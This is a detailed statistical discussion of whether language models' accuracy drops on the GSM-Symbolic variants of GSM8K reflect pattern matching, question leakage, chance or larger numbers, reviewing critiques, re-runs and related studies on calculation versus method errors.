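Even if leaked questions explained the entire drop, it wouldn't follow that the models can't reason. A student who has seen the exam paper in advance gets too high a mark but might have passed without seeing it, and the teacher has to set a new paper to find out.

The questions in GSM1k were new, and the models with inflated GSM8K scores still did reasonably well on them. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved half of the new questions, almost as many as Llama-2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Math-Shepherd had the second-largest gap but solved 75 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models can reason, though not as well as their GSM8K scores suggest. Wu and colleagues conclude something similar about Qwen2.5. It improved more than Llama 3.1 after further training on freshly generated arithmetic, and they judge it better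 at maths than Llama 3.1 despite the leak.

Contamination weakens the argument that the drop shows pattern matching. That argument assumes the model lost accuracy because the questions changed. If a leak raised the original score, that score overstated the model's ability, and the part of the drop explained by the leak can't also count as evidence of fragility. According to the critique from ICLR Blogposts, even a statistically significant drop doesn't imply a lack of reasoning.

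Sceptics reply that a model that benefits from a leak was using memory where it seemed to reason, and that nobody could tell from its answers. Wu and colleagues found coherent, step-by-step solutions in Qwen's responses to questions it had seen only in part. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose, but only correct rewards brought steady gains on the fresh arithmetic. They attribute the rise on MATH-500, which looked like progress in reasoning, to better retrieval of memorised answers. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes more generally that contamination can rarely be ruled out, so a high score is weaker evidence of ability than it appears.

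The reply is right that a correct answer to a leaked question is poor evidence of reasoning, however convincing the steps look. But such an answer doesn't show that the model didn't reason, and it remains unexplained how Phi-3.5-mini solved 82 percent of the variants. Sceptics could answer that the model relied on memory there too, after training on many questions of the same type. That may be true, and results on GSM1k can't rule it out, because its writers deliberately imitated GSM8K. But such training would help with both the original questions and the variants, so the drop in accuracy isn't evidence for it. To test for it, researchers would need problems that look unfamiliar to the model but are no harder to solve.

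## The view that most of the drops could be chance

Both pattern matching and leaked questions would explain why a model does worse on altered questions, but neither is needed if chance can explain the gap. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argue in their ICLR Blogposts critique that chance could explain the gap for most of the 25 models. They object that Mirzadeh and colleagues relied on a "hand-wavy" criterion of one standard deviation and ran no significance test. Ivanova and colleagues ran their own tests on the published table because the answers to individual questions weren't public.

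### Each answer as a weighted coin toss

Ivanova and colleagues treat each answer as a separate toss of a weighted coin, as they did in explaining the rising variance. A model may get one sum wrong and a similar one right even if it doesn't answer at random, so its score depends partly on which questions and numbers are in the test.

A score on 100 questions leaves a wide range of possible values for the model's underlying probability of answering correctly. For Llama3-8b-instruct, which answered 74 of the original questions correctly, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from about 65 to 82 percent. Its scores on the 50 sets of variants lie between about 69 and 81 percent. GPT-4o's interval runs from 89 to 98 percent, and its scores on the variants range from about 91 to 98 percent. The variation between sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found noteworthy, is no larger than chance would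 produce.

For 21 of the 25 models, the interval around the original score also contains the average score on the variants. The exceptions are Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1, which did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8b, which did better. Gemma2-9b's variant average of 79.1 percent is barely inside its interval, which starts at 79.0.

### Fisher's exact test

Ivanova and colleagues then used Fisher's exact test to compare each model's two scores directly. Phi-2, for example, answered 53 of the 100 original questions correctly and 41.4 percent of the variants, or about 2,070 of 5,000. If all 5,100 answers were put into a bag and 100 were drawn at random, between 41 and 42 of them would be correct on average. About 2 percent of such draws would be at least as unusual as 53 correct answers, in either direction. This makes the p-value about 0.02, so the drop is significant at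 the 95 percent level.

For Phi-3.5-mini, a random draw would contain about 82 correct answers on average, and the model actually got 88. A gap at least this large occurs in roughly 15 percent of draws, so the model's drop of 5.9 points is not statistically significant.

Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. The four that differed significantly are the same four whose variant averages fall outside the Wilson intervals.

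### Two of the four results rest on suspect rows

In the Apple paper's table, Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b each have the same variant average as their instruction-tuned version, probably because of a copying error. In the other three pairs with matching variant averages, the two models also have the same score on the original questions, so each row may at least compare figures from a single model. But Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b have different original scores from their instruction-tuned versions, so their rows probably compare one model's original score with the other model's variant average.

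Gemma-7b scored 50 percent on the original questions and Gemma-7b-it, the instruction-tuned version, scored 33 percent, yet the table lists both as averaging 25.6 percent on the variants. That average fits Gemma-7b-it much better. If it were also right for Gemma-7b, that model would have done slightly better on the harder questions with an extra clause, where it is listed at 26.0 percent. Gemma-7b-it falls to 6.0 percent on those questions. When Długosz and colleagues ran the models again, Gemma-7b averaged 47.7 percent on the variants and Gemma-7b-it averaged 22.8 percent.

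The Llama3-8b row has the same problem. Its variant average of 74.6 percent is far above the model's original score of 61 but close to the instruction-tuned version's original score of 74. In the re-run, the base model averaged only 47.4 percent on the variants, which turned a significant rise into a drop.

Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the same figures in the 2025 conference version and in a later revision that replies to the critique. Without the two suspect rows, the table has no significant rise and two significant drops, both larger than 11 points (Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1).

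### Many small drops in the same direction

A drop that is too small to stand out for one model can still be part of a pattern across models. Most of the 25 models did worse on the variants, so Ivanova and colleagues also tested the models as a group. They left out some of the 25 because related models tend to behave alike and so don't provide separate evidence. Examples are a base model and its instruction-tuned version, two sizes of Phi, and two versions of Mistral's model.

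They instead formed two groups of seven models, one with the latest and largest instruction-tuned model from each family and the other with the smallest. The table gives the accuracy drops from the Apple paper in percentage points.

| Group of largest models | Drop | Group of smallest models | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27b-it | 3.7 | Gemma2-2b-it | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1 | GPT-4o-mini | 3.3 |
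| o1-preview | 3.3 | o1-mini | −1.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.9 | Phi-3.5-mini | 5.9 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.3 | 6.0 | Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.3 | 6.0 |
| Mathstral-7b | 6.0 | Mathstral-7b | 6.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | −0.6 | Llama3-8b-instruct | −0.6 |

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test accounts for both the direction and the relative size of the changes. It ranks the seven changes from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of those that go against the trend. In the group of largest models, only Llama3-8b-instruct improved, and its change is the second smallest, so the sum is 2. If each change were equally likely to be a rise or a drop, there would be 2⁷ = 128 equally likely combinations of signs. Three of them give a sum of 2 or less, so the probability is 3/128, or 0.023. Doubling it to allow for a trend in either direction gives a p-value of 0.047.

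In the group of smallest models, two improved, and their changes rank first and second, so the sum of their ranks is 3. Five of the 128 combinations give a sum of 3 or less, and the two-sided p-value is 0.078.

One p-value is therefore just below 0.05 and the other is above it. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that there is "some, albeit weak, evidence" of a general drop. They also note that the result for the largest models isn't significant at the 99 percent level (p < 0.01). That adds little for the two-sided test, because with seven models the smallest possible p-value is 2/128, or 0.016, even if every model gets worse.

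The result is also sensitive to individual figures. In the re-run, Llama3-8b-instruct gets worse instead of better. Combining the re-run's figures for the open models with the original figures for OpenAI's models changes the p-values to 0.016 for the largest models and 0.047 for the smallest, which is somewhat stronger evidence for a general drop.

However, choosing one model per family doesn't make the results independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have unusually convenient numbers, models from different companies would all do better on them, and nearly all the changes would have the same sign. The Wilcoxon test can't distinguish such an accident from a drop that would also appear with other questions.

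### Fifty variants are not fifty separate questions

The coin-toss model has a similar flaw with the variants, because it treats the answers to them as independent. A language model that can't solve the problem about Sophie's toys will probably fail most of its 50 variants, and one that solves it easily will get nearly all of them right. The answer to one variant therefore helps to predict the answers to the others.

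This effect was strong in the re-run. On 56 of the 100 templates, Gemma2-27b-it got the original question and all 50 variants right or got all of them wrong. The model solved 87.6 percent of the variants overall. If its answers had been independent, the probability of getting all 51 questions in a template right would have been about 0.001, and we would expect such a uniform result on fewer than one template in 100.

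Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which Ivanova and colleagues recommend, explains how to adjust standard errors when a test contains clusters of related questions. The usual formula squares each answer's deviation from the average and adds up the squares, while the clustered formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring the totals. When deviations within a cluster go in the same direction, they produce a larger total, which increases the standard error.

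Phi-3.5-mini solved 79.4 percent of the 5,000 variants in the re-run. If the answers were independent, the standard error of that average would be √(0.794 × 0.206 / 5,000), or about 0.6 points. But the variants come from only 100 templates. To account for this, we can split the variance of a single answer, 0.794 × 0.206 = 0.163, into two parts. The model's scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which implies that about 0.059 of the variance comes from differences between variants of the same template. The remaining 0.104 comes from differences between templates. The standard error is then √(0.104/100 + 0.059/5,000), or about 3.2 points. The 5,000 variants therefore measure the model's general accuracy on such problems about as precisely as 155 unrelated questions would.

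Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that the shared templates probably also explain why the scores on the 50 sets vary less than coin tosses would. They would have preferred to give each template its own probability, but they didn't have the individual answers they needed to do so.

Fisher's test pools all the answers, which makes the average on the variants look more precise than it is and can produce false alarms. But pooling can also hide a real drop, because it ignores which 50 variants came from each original question. Comparing each question with its own variants would remove the differences in difficulty between templates and make a real drop easier to detect.

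### A regression with a difficulty for each template

Długosz and colleagues had the individual answers because they ran 20 of the 21 open models themselves. They left out OpenAI's four models, mainly because of the cost, and one Phi model that they couldn't get to work on their hardware. For each model, they fitted a logistic regression of this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × V + u

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. Each template has its own u, which represents how easy that template is for the model. The coefficient b measures how much changing the question affects the odds after accounting for the template's difficulty. If b is negative, the variants are harder for the model.

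Phi-3.5-mini's odds of answering a variant correctly are about 0.33 times its odds on the original question. If the model has a 90 percent chance of solving an original question (odds of 9 to 1), it has about a 75 percent chance of solving a variant (odds of about 3 to 1). Its average accuracy drops less, by 7.6 points, partly because it solves some templates almost every time, whatever numbers they contain.

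The team used bootstrapping to find out how much the result depends on the particular templates. They drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and kept each template's original question and all its variants together. They then fitted the regression again. They did this 2,000 times for each model. The p-value is twice the share of these fits in which b has the less common sign. For Phi-3.5-mini it is 0.013, so the variants came out easier in fewer than 1 in 100 of the fits.

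Eight of the 20 models showed a significant drop, and none showed a significant rise. The table gives the re-run's results for those eight. The last column gives the p-value after correcting for testing 20 models.

| Model | Original questions (%) | Variants, average (%) | Accuracy drop | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 20.3 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
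| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 7.6 | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| Gemma2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 7.9 | 0.024 | 0.432 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 | 0.025 | 0.432 |
| Llama3-8b | 55.0 | 47.4 | 7.6 | 0.026 | 0.432 |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 0.030 | 0.443 |
| Mathstral-7b | 82.0 | 75.1 | 6.9 | 0.042 | 0.588 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 8.2 | 0.043 | 0.588 |

The correction is necessary because 20 tests at the 95 percent level would produce one false alarm on average if no model had a real drop. The team used the Holm-Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next smallest by 19 and so on, and raises any corrected value that would fall below the one before it to match it. After the correction, only Phi-2's drop remains significant. The method is strict because it is designed to keep the risk of even one false alarm below 5 percent. It is better suited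 to identifying individual models that certainly have a drop than to deciding whether models tend to do worse in general.

The eight significant results are more than chance would usually produce, and chance would be expected to produce some rises too. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and only Mistral-7b-v0.3 scored higher, by 2.5 points. This is weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be, because the models share the same questions and many are closely related, but it is still hard to explain if there is no general drop on these questions.

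Some of the individual results are borderline. The team first fitted each regression once and used a standard approximation for the p-value. That method also gave significant results for Gemma2-2b, where the software failed to find a stable solution, and for Llama3-8b-instruct, whose bootstrapped p-value is 0.078, so the count could have been ten instead of eight.

### The drops with a different prompt

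Długosz and colleagues tested the eight models again with new prompts. One prompt reworded the solutions to the eight worked examples and dropped the instruction to think step by step. Another arranged each solution under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". They also tried two prompts that ask for computer code, which are more relevant to the question of arithmetic.

Only Phi-2 and Gemma-2b still had a significant drop with the reworded examples, and only Phi-2 did with the headings. The eight models lost an average of 9.2 points with the original prompt, 4.0 with the reworded examples and 3.2 with the headings. Phi-3.5-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 0.2 with the reworded examples, because its score on the original questions fell by 14 points while its score on the variants fell by less than 7.

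For Gemma2-9b and Mathstral, the team suggests that the models had reproduced patterns from their training data, which the familiar prompt helped to bring out. This concedes Mirzadeh and colleagues' point, but only for two models. Chance could also explain why the two models' drops shrank with the reworded examples. The team chose the eight models because they had significant drops in the first test, and a group chosen this way will usually include some whose drops were exaggerated by chance. Those drops would tend to shrink in any further test. The two models still lost 5.5 and 4.3 points with the reworded examples, so their drops became too small to be significant but didn't disappear.

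### How far the critics go

Neither group of critics argues that the models reason. Ivanova and colleagues deny only that a significant drop would show that the models don't. They also find that all 25 models do significantly worse when a question contains an irrelevant clause, and they consider this the most interesting result for the debate. Długosz and colleagues call the conclusion that the models don't reason premature, and they leave open how far school maths problems can measure reasoning.

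Długosz and colleagues go a little too far in calling the drop "strikingly less prevalent" than the Apple paper implied, since some of the drops that aren't statistically significant may still be real. The 20 models lost an average of 5.9 points in the original experiment and 5.3 in the re-run, so the overall drop was about the same size even though the figures for individual models changed a lot. Chance is still a reasonable explanation for a modest drop in a single model, such as Phi-3-mini, which lost 4.3 points the first time and 1.3 the second.

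For the models as a group, chance is a less convincing explanation of the drops. But the re-run used the same 100 questions, so it can't rule out that the drops came from which questions happened to be chosen. A more informative test would use templates made from some of the other 1,219 questions in the GSM8K test.

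## The view that the altered questions are harder

If the models as a group really do worse on the variants, it may be because the variants are harder. The steps are the same, but 71 + 47 + 30 is a harder sum than 31 + 8 + 9.

The toys question is an example of this number shift. The original has 62 toys in total, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500, so it can never produce the original question. In their critique from ICLR Blogposts, Ivanova and colleagues propose smaller ranges that would include it, with 10 to 100 toys and 4 to 40 balls. They also point out that 4 to 40 balls is more realistic for one tube than the template's 85 to 200.

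### The cost of larger numbers in one template

To estimate how much the larger ranges matter, Ivanova and colleagues tested Phi-3.5-mini and Llama3-8b-instruct on plain additions such as "What is 147 + 562?". Both models made more mistakes as the numbers got longer. The team fitted a formula that predicts the chance of a correct sum from the number of digits and carries. For Phi-3.5-mini, the predicted chance is about 95 percent for two two-digit numbers without a carry and 92 percent for two three-digit numbers.

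The toys question takes two additions and a subtraction, which the team treated as equally hard. They drew 512 sets of numbers from the template's ranges and estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get the three operations right 94.9, 94.1 and 92.0 percent of the time. Multiplying these gives an 82.1 percent chance of getting all three right. With the smaller ranges, the chance is 86.6 percent, a difference of 4.5 points. The model's actual drop over all 100 questions was 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the chance is 98.2 percent with the template's ranges and 99.0 percent with the smaller ones, a difference of 0.8 points. That fits the original experiment, in which this model showed no drop.

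This estimate covers one template, and the team acknowledges that applying it to the others is an extrapolation. The figures for Phi-3.5-mini also look too pessimistic. If arithmetic errors alone spoiled 13 percent of its answers to a three-step question with small numbers, its score of 88 percent on the original questions would leave hardly any room for other mistakes.

### Arithmetic in a model's own solutions

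Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated the objection. They say they kept the numbers close to the original ones to test logic and not arithmetic, and widened the ranges a little so that each template could produce enough valid questions. In Appendix A.6, they argue that the larger numbers are still well within the models' abilities.

They first counted the digits in the answers. The variants have somewhat more three-digit answers and fewer shorter ones, but the great majority still have fewer than five digits. This is a coarse measure, since an answer that changes from 14 to 90 keeps the same number of digits. They also tested Gemma2-9b and Phi-3-medium on separate arithmetic problems, with at least 1,000 for each operation and answer length. Both models were almost perfect at addition and subtraction up to four digits.

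Their most relevant check used equations from Gemma2-9b-it's own solutions. The two sides were equal in 98.9 percent of the equations on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the variants. This 0.6-point difference compounds over a solution, because a GSM8K question takes two to eight steps and a single slip usually spoils the answer. If every step contains one calculation and slips are independent, the chance that an n-step solution has no slips is 0.989ⁿ on GSM8K and 0.983ⁿ on the variants.

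| Steps | No slips, GSM8K (%) | No slips, variants (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 95.7 | 93.4 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 93.6 | 90.2 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 91.5 | 87.2 | 4.3 |

In the Apple paper, Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy dropped by 7.9 points. Slips in a typical four-step question would explain 2.3 points, less than a third of that drop. In the re-run by Długosz and colleagues, the model dropped only 3.4 points, and slips would explain about two thirds. Weaker models could lose more.

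Mirzadeh and colleagues' conclusion is mainly about the questions with added clauses, where they think arithmetic errors are unlikely to explain the large drops. The same calculation supports this view. With two extra clauses, 97.1 percent of Gemma2-9b-it's equations were correct. At that rate, even eight-step solutions would be free of arithmetic errors 79 percent of the time, but the model answered only 41.8 percent of those questions correctly.

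### Controlling for the size of the numbers

Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the 100 original questions with those in the variants, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The statistic was 0.12, which means that at some value, the share of numbers at or below it is 12 percentage points lower in the variants. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

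They say this contradicts the statement in Appendix A.6 that "the range of numbers does not increase significantly". But one team measured the digits in the answers and the other measured the numbers in the questions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues had themselves reported more three-digit answers. The teams actually disagree about whether a modest shift affects the scores.

Długosz and colleagues calculated a digit load for each question, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. Multiplying a number by ten adds 1 to the load. The original toys question contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, so its load is 1.49 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.79, or about 5.1. A variant with 40 blocks, 25 animals, 60 rings and 225 toys in total has a load of about 7.1.

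The team then added the digit load, L, to the regression that had found significant drops for eight of the 20 models:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × V + c × L + u

As before, V indicates whether a question is a variant or an original, and u is how easy its template is. The coefficient b now measures the effect of changing the question beyond the effect of larger numbers. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of digit load multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.74. At that rate, if a model had a 90 percent chance of answering the original toys question correctly, the larger numbers alone would lower its chance on the variant above to about 83 percent.

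The table shows the odds of answering a variant correctly divided by the odds for an original question. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Model | Relative odds | Relative odds, controlling for number size | p-value after controlling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| Gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Gemma2-9b | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
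| Mathstral-7b | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.133 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.207 |

Four of the eight models no longer have a significant drop: Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2b, Gemma-7b-it and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1. But a drop can lose its significance without shrinking much. Gemma-2b's relative odds rise only from 0.42 to 0.49, enough to push a borderline p-value over 0.05. On the regression's log scale, number size accounts for about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini, two fifths for Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1, and a fifth for Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b-it. It accounts for almost none of the effect for Gemma2-9b, Mathstral and Llama3-8b.

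The digit load may also miss some of the difficulty. It leaves out fractions, decimals and numbers written as words, and it is the same for 20 × 30 and 24 × 25, though the second is harder.

### Leaving the sums to a computer

A more direct way to remove arithmetic mistakes is to let a computer do the arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models to write a short Python function for each question and then ran the code. The models still had to choose the steps but no longer had to calculate. Larger numbers then made no significant difference for any of the eight models, with either of two code prompts.

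The change was greatest for Phi-2. With the simpler code prompt, it solved 63 percent of the original questions and 66.6 percent of the variants, so its drop of 20.3 points became a gain of 3.6. Its score on the original questions rose only 3 points, as we would expect if the larger numbers in the variants had caused the drop. If Phi-2 had relied on memorised solutions to the original questions, writing code would more likely have lowered that score.

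Across the eight models, the average drop fell from 9.2 points with the original prompt to 1.3 with one code prompt, and with the other, accuracy rose by 0.4 points on average. Arithmetic can't explain all of this change, because the prompts that only reworded or rearranged the worked examples cut the average drop by more than half. With the simpler code prompt, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy still dropped by 4.4 points, with a p-value just under 0.05.

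### Different failures in different models

Długosz and colleagues conclude from these experiments that the models fail for different reasons. They attribute Phi-2's drop to weak arithmetic. Gemma-2b's drop persisted with the reworded examples but disappeared with the headings, which set out the given quantities, so they suspect that it has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object.

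The team attributes the drops in Gemma2-9b's and Mathstral's accuracy to learned patterns because both models had a significant drop only with the original prompt, and larger numbers didn't explain that drop. This argument by elimination isn't very secure, because larger numbers did significantly lower both models' accuracy when the team reworded the examples.

With the new prompts in ordinary language, Llama3-8b's score on the original questions fell from 55 percent to 21 with the reworded examples and 16 with the headings, and it often gave no answer. The team compares this to people who struggle to do two tasks at once, here following an unfamiliar format and solving a problem. That may explain the low scores with the new prompts, but not why the model did worse on the variants with the old prompt.

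The team presents these profiles as hypotheses that would need to be confirmed by examining the models' internals. They also grant the pattern-matching view more than the count of two models suggests. Five of the eight models had no significant drop with any of the four new prompts, which the team interprets as partial reliance on superficial patterns, although extreme sensitivity to the format could produce the same result.

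### Errors of calculation and errors of method

The wrong answers that Długosz and colleagues print include one by Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 to a variant of the toys question with 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total. The model added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and said that the question contained an error. A score that counts only final answers doesn't distinguish the mistake in calculation from the mistake in method.

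Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated the two kinds of error. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each at six levels of number size. At the first level, each new number had as many digits as the one it replaced. At the second level, the numbers ranged from 100 to 1,000, and at the sixth, from 1 million to 10 million.

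When a model answered incorrectly, GPT-4o translated the model's solution into code that followed the same steps. If the code produced the right answer, the model had only miscalculated or miscopied a number. If the code's answer was wrong too, the researchers counted an error of method, even if the solution also contained a miscalculation. They checked 200 classifications by hand and found 197 correct. The table gives errors as a percentage of all answers.

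| Model | Calculation, same digits | Calculation, 100 to 1,000 | Method, same digits | Method, 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2b | 3.6 | 14.7 | 24.3 | 30.9 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 9.3 | 25.1 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Mathstral-7b | 2.0 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 11.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.5 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 6.9 |

For the four smaller models, most of the extra errors are miscalculations. Phi-3-mini almost never miscalculated when the numbers stayed short, which is another reason to doubt the 13 percent estimate for its successor, Phi-3.5-mini. The numbers in the GSM-Symbolic variants are mostly smaller than those in the 100 to 1,000 range, so the effect should be weaker there.

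But errors of method increased too, and larger numbers shouldn't affect the choice of steps. At the highest level, Gemma2-2b used a wrong method in 38.5 percent of its answers, about 14 points more than at the lowest. The rates for GPT-4o and o3-mini barely changed between the two levels. The smaller models still used the right method some of the time. On 100 questions with the largest numbers, Gemma2-2b used it on 59 when it had one attempt at each, and at least once on 94 when it had 48 attempts at each. That looks more like fragility than inability, although 48 attempts also give the model more chances to find the right method by luck.

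Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in six models. They made 250 templates and used each to generate 1,000 variants with numbers up to 99 and 1,000 with numbers up to 9,999. On average, calculation errors rose from 3.3 percent of answers on the original questions to 17.9 percent with the smaller numbers and 44.8 percent with the larger ones. Errors of method rose from 9.9 to 14.1 and then 19.2 percent. Calculation errors made up nearly four fifths of the drop in accuracy between the original questions and the smaller-number variants. However, the original questions came from GSM8K's training set, so the models may have seen them before.

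The sorting was also less reliable for errors of method. Another language model rewrote each solution with letters in place of numbers, and in a manual check it did this correctly for 96 percent of the calculation errors but only 79 percent of the errors of method.

Some errors of method may even come from reasonable readings of a strange question. In one template, a laundromat charges a certain price "for a washer" and a customer washes several loads. When the price was $50 and there were 23 loads, Llama-3.1-70b multiplied the two. When the price was $5,274, it treated the washer as a single purchase. The model made 48 errors of method in 1,000 variants with the smaller numbers and 855 with the larger ones. Yang and colleagues suspect that the longer numbers changed the output, but $5,274 is also a more plausible price for buying a washing machine than for using one.

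### Is arithmetic part of reasoning?

Ivanova and colleagues distinguish translating a word problem into operations from carrying those operations out. They count only the translation as reasoning, consider the calculation mechanical, and suggest giving models a calculator. Długosz and colleagues agree that arithmetic failures shouldn't count as reasoning errors.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested separately whether models could write the expression for a word problem and whether they could calculate its value. For a question about how much Weng earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour, they asked for the expression 12 × (50/60) in one test, and in the other they gave the model that expression and asked for its value. Without step-by-step working, the models were better at writing expressions than at calculating them.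 Cheng and colleagues argue that lower scores on altered questions, including those in GSM-Symbolic, can therefore come from arithmetic rather than poor reasoning.

The evidence from Cheng and colleagues applies only loosely to GSM-Symbolic, where the models wrote out their steps. When Cheng and colleagues let models do this, accuracy on the calculations rose by an average of 59 points in four of them. Writing expressions was also difficult. Without writing out its steps, Llama-3 8B got 45.7 percent of the expressions right when letters replaced the numbers.

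Mirzadeh and colleagues also wanted to test logic and not arithmetic, but the two are harder to separate under their idea of reasoning, which they connect with the ability to apply known steps to larger inputs. Adding three-digit numbers takes the same procedure as adding two-digit numbers, with one more column. A model that can reliably add only short numbers may be recalling familiar sums instead of following the procedure, which would also be a kind of pattern matching.

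Shrestha and colleagues suspect that models rely on memory for arithmetic. In word problems with numbers from 100 to 1,000, Phi-3-mini got 281 sums wrong. When they gave it each of those sums separately, it got only 89 wrong. They think it had learned such sums mainly in isolation and struggled to use them inside a story. But they retested only the sums it had failed, and any solver that makes occasional slips would do better on those at a second attempt.

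Even if arithmetic counts as reasoning, an addition error is poor evidence that models copy the steps of familiar solutions. A model that writes 71 + 47 + 30 = 158 has chosen the right numbers and the right operation, and we can't tell from the mistake how it chose them. A method error that appears only when the numbers change is better evidence. For Phi-3-mini, method errors rose by 1.4 points between the two lowest levels of number size, while calculation errors rose by 5.7.

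## What the one, two and 95 percent levels test

We need to know whether chance could explain a drop in a model's accuracy before we ask whether larger numbers, leaked questions or pattern matching caused it, and the answer depends on the statistical test. In the Apple paper, Gemma2-9b scored 87 percent on the original questions and averaged 79.1 percent across the sets of variants, with a standard deviation of 2.99 points.

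The table below shows three ways to judge this 7.9-point drop. Each divides the drop by an estimate of how far chance typically moves it.

| Test | Chance variation (points) | Drop divided by chance variation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sample t-test | 0.42 | 18.7 | below 0.001 |
| Original questions as one more set | 2.99 | 2.6 | 0.01 |
| Pooled two-sample test | 4.10 | 1.9 | 0.054 |

The drop is significant at the 95 percent level if the division gives more than 1.96. It is therefore significant in two of the tests and just below the threshold in the third. The results differ because the tests' estimates of chance variation differ almost tenfold.

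### The original questions as one more set

The remark about one standard deviation treats the original questions as a 51st set of variants. If their names and numbers were nothing special, Gemma2-9b's score on them would typically differ from 79.1 percent by about 3 points, like its score on any other set.

Scores like these roughly follow a bell curve, where about 16 percent of values lie more than one standard deviation above the centre and 2.3 percent lie more than two above it. The 95 percent level is named for the 95 percent of values that lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, above or below. Two standard deviations and the 95 percent level are therefore almost the same threshold, provided that the standard deviation is the right measure of chance variation.

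One standard deviation is a much weaker criterion. Gemma2-9b would have met it with 83 correct answers, since the threshold is a score above 82.1. Even if changing the questions made no difference to any model, about one model in six would score at least one standard deviation above its average on the variants, and nearly one in three would score at least that far above or below it.

Gemma2-9b's 87 correct answers are well past this level, at 2.6 standard deviations. Using the same 100 underlying problems in every set makes the comparison fairer, because their difficulty affects the original and variant scores alike. But it also means the comparison can't show whether the drop would be similar with 100 other problems.

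### The one-sample t-test

In Appendix A.3, Mirzadeh and colleagues use a one-sample t-test to check whether the 50 variant scores could come from a population whose average is exactly 87. The average of 50 scores varies much less than a single score. Its standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of 50, or 2.99 / 7.07 = 0.42 points, and the drop in accuracy is almost 19 times that.

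By this test, 23 of the 25 models in the table, all except GPT-4o and Llama3-8b-instruct, show a significant difference. Two of the 23, Llama3-8b and o1-mini, did better on the variants.

The test overstates the evidence because it treats the 87 as exact, when it is a single score on 100 questions. The standard error of 0.42 points measures only how precisely we know the average on the variants. Generating more variants would reduce it, but we would learn nothing more about the original questions. With 5,000 sets instead of 50, the same drop would be 187 standard errors.

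By this test, nearly nine in ten of the 50 variant sets would differ significantly from the rest, although all of them come from the same templates. Suppose we treat one set's score as exact and test the other sets against it. The difference is significant if that score is more than about 0.85 points from the average of 79.1. Each set has 100 questions, so its score is a whole number, and only 79 is close enough. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 13 percent of sets would score 79.

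Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions. They keep the t-test because they expect a true reasoner's answers to hardly vary. "How steady a reasoner's answers should be" discusses this argument.

### The pooled two-sample test

The critique from ICLR Blogposts treats the original questions and the variants as two independent samples. A simple version of this approach is the pooled two-sample test. Gemma2-9b answered 87 of the 100 original questions and about 3,955 of the 5,000 variants correctly, so its overall share of correct answers is 4,042 / 5,100, or 0.793. If the true accuracy is the same on both, the standard error of the difference is

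√(0.793 × 0.207 × (1/100 + 1/5,000)) = 0.041, or 4.1 points.

The drop is then 1.9 standard errors. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 original questions, so even with unlimited variants, the standard error would only fall to 4.05 points.

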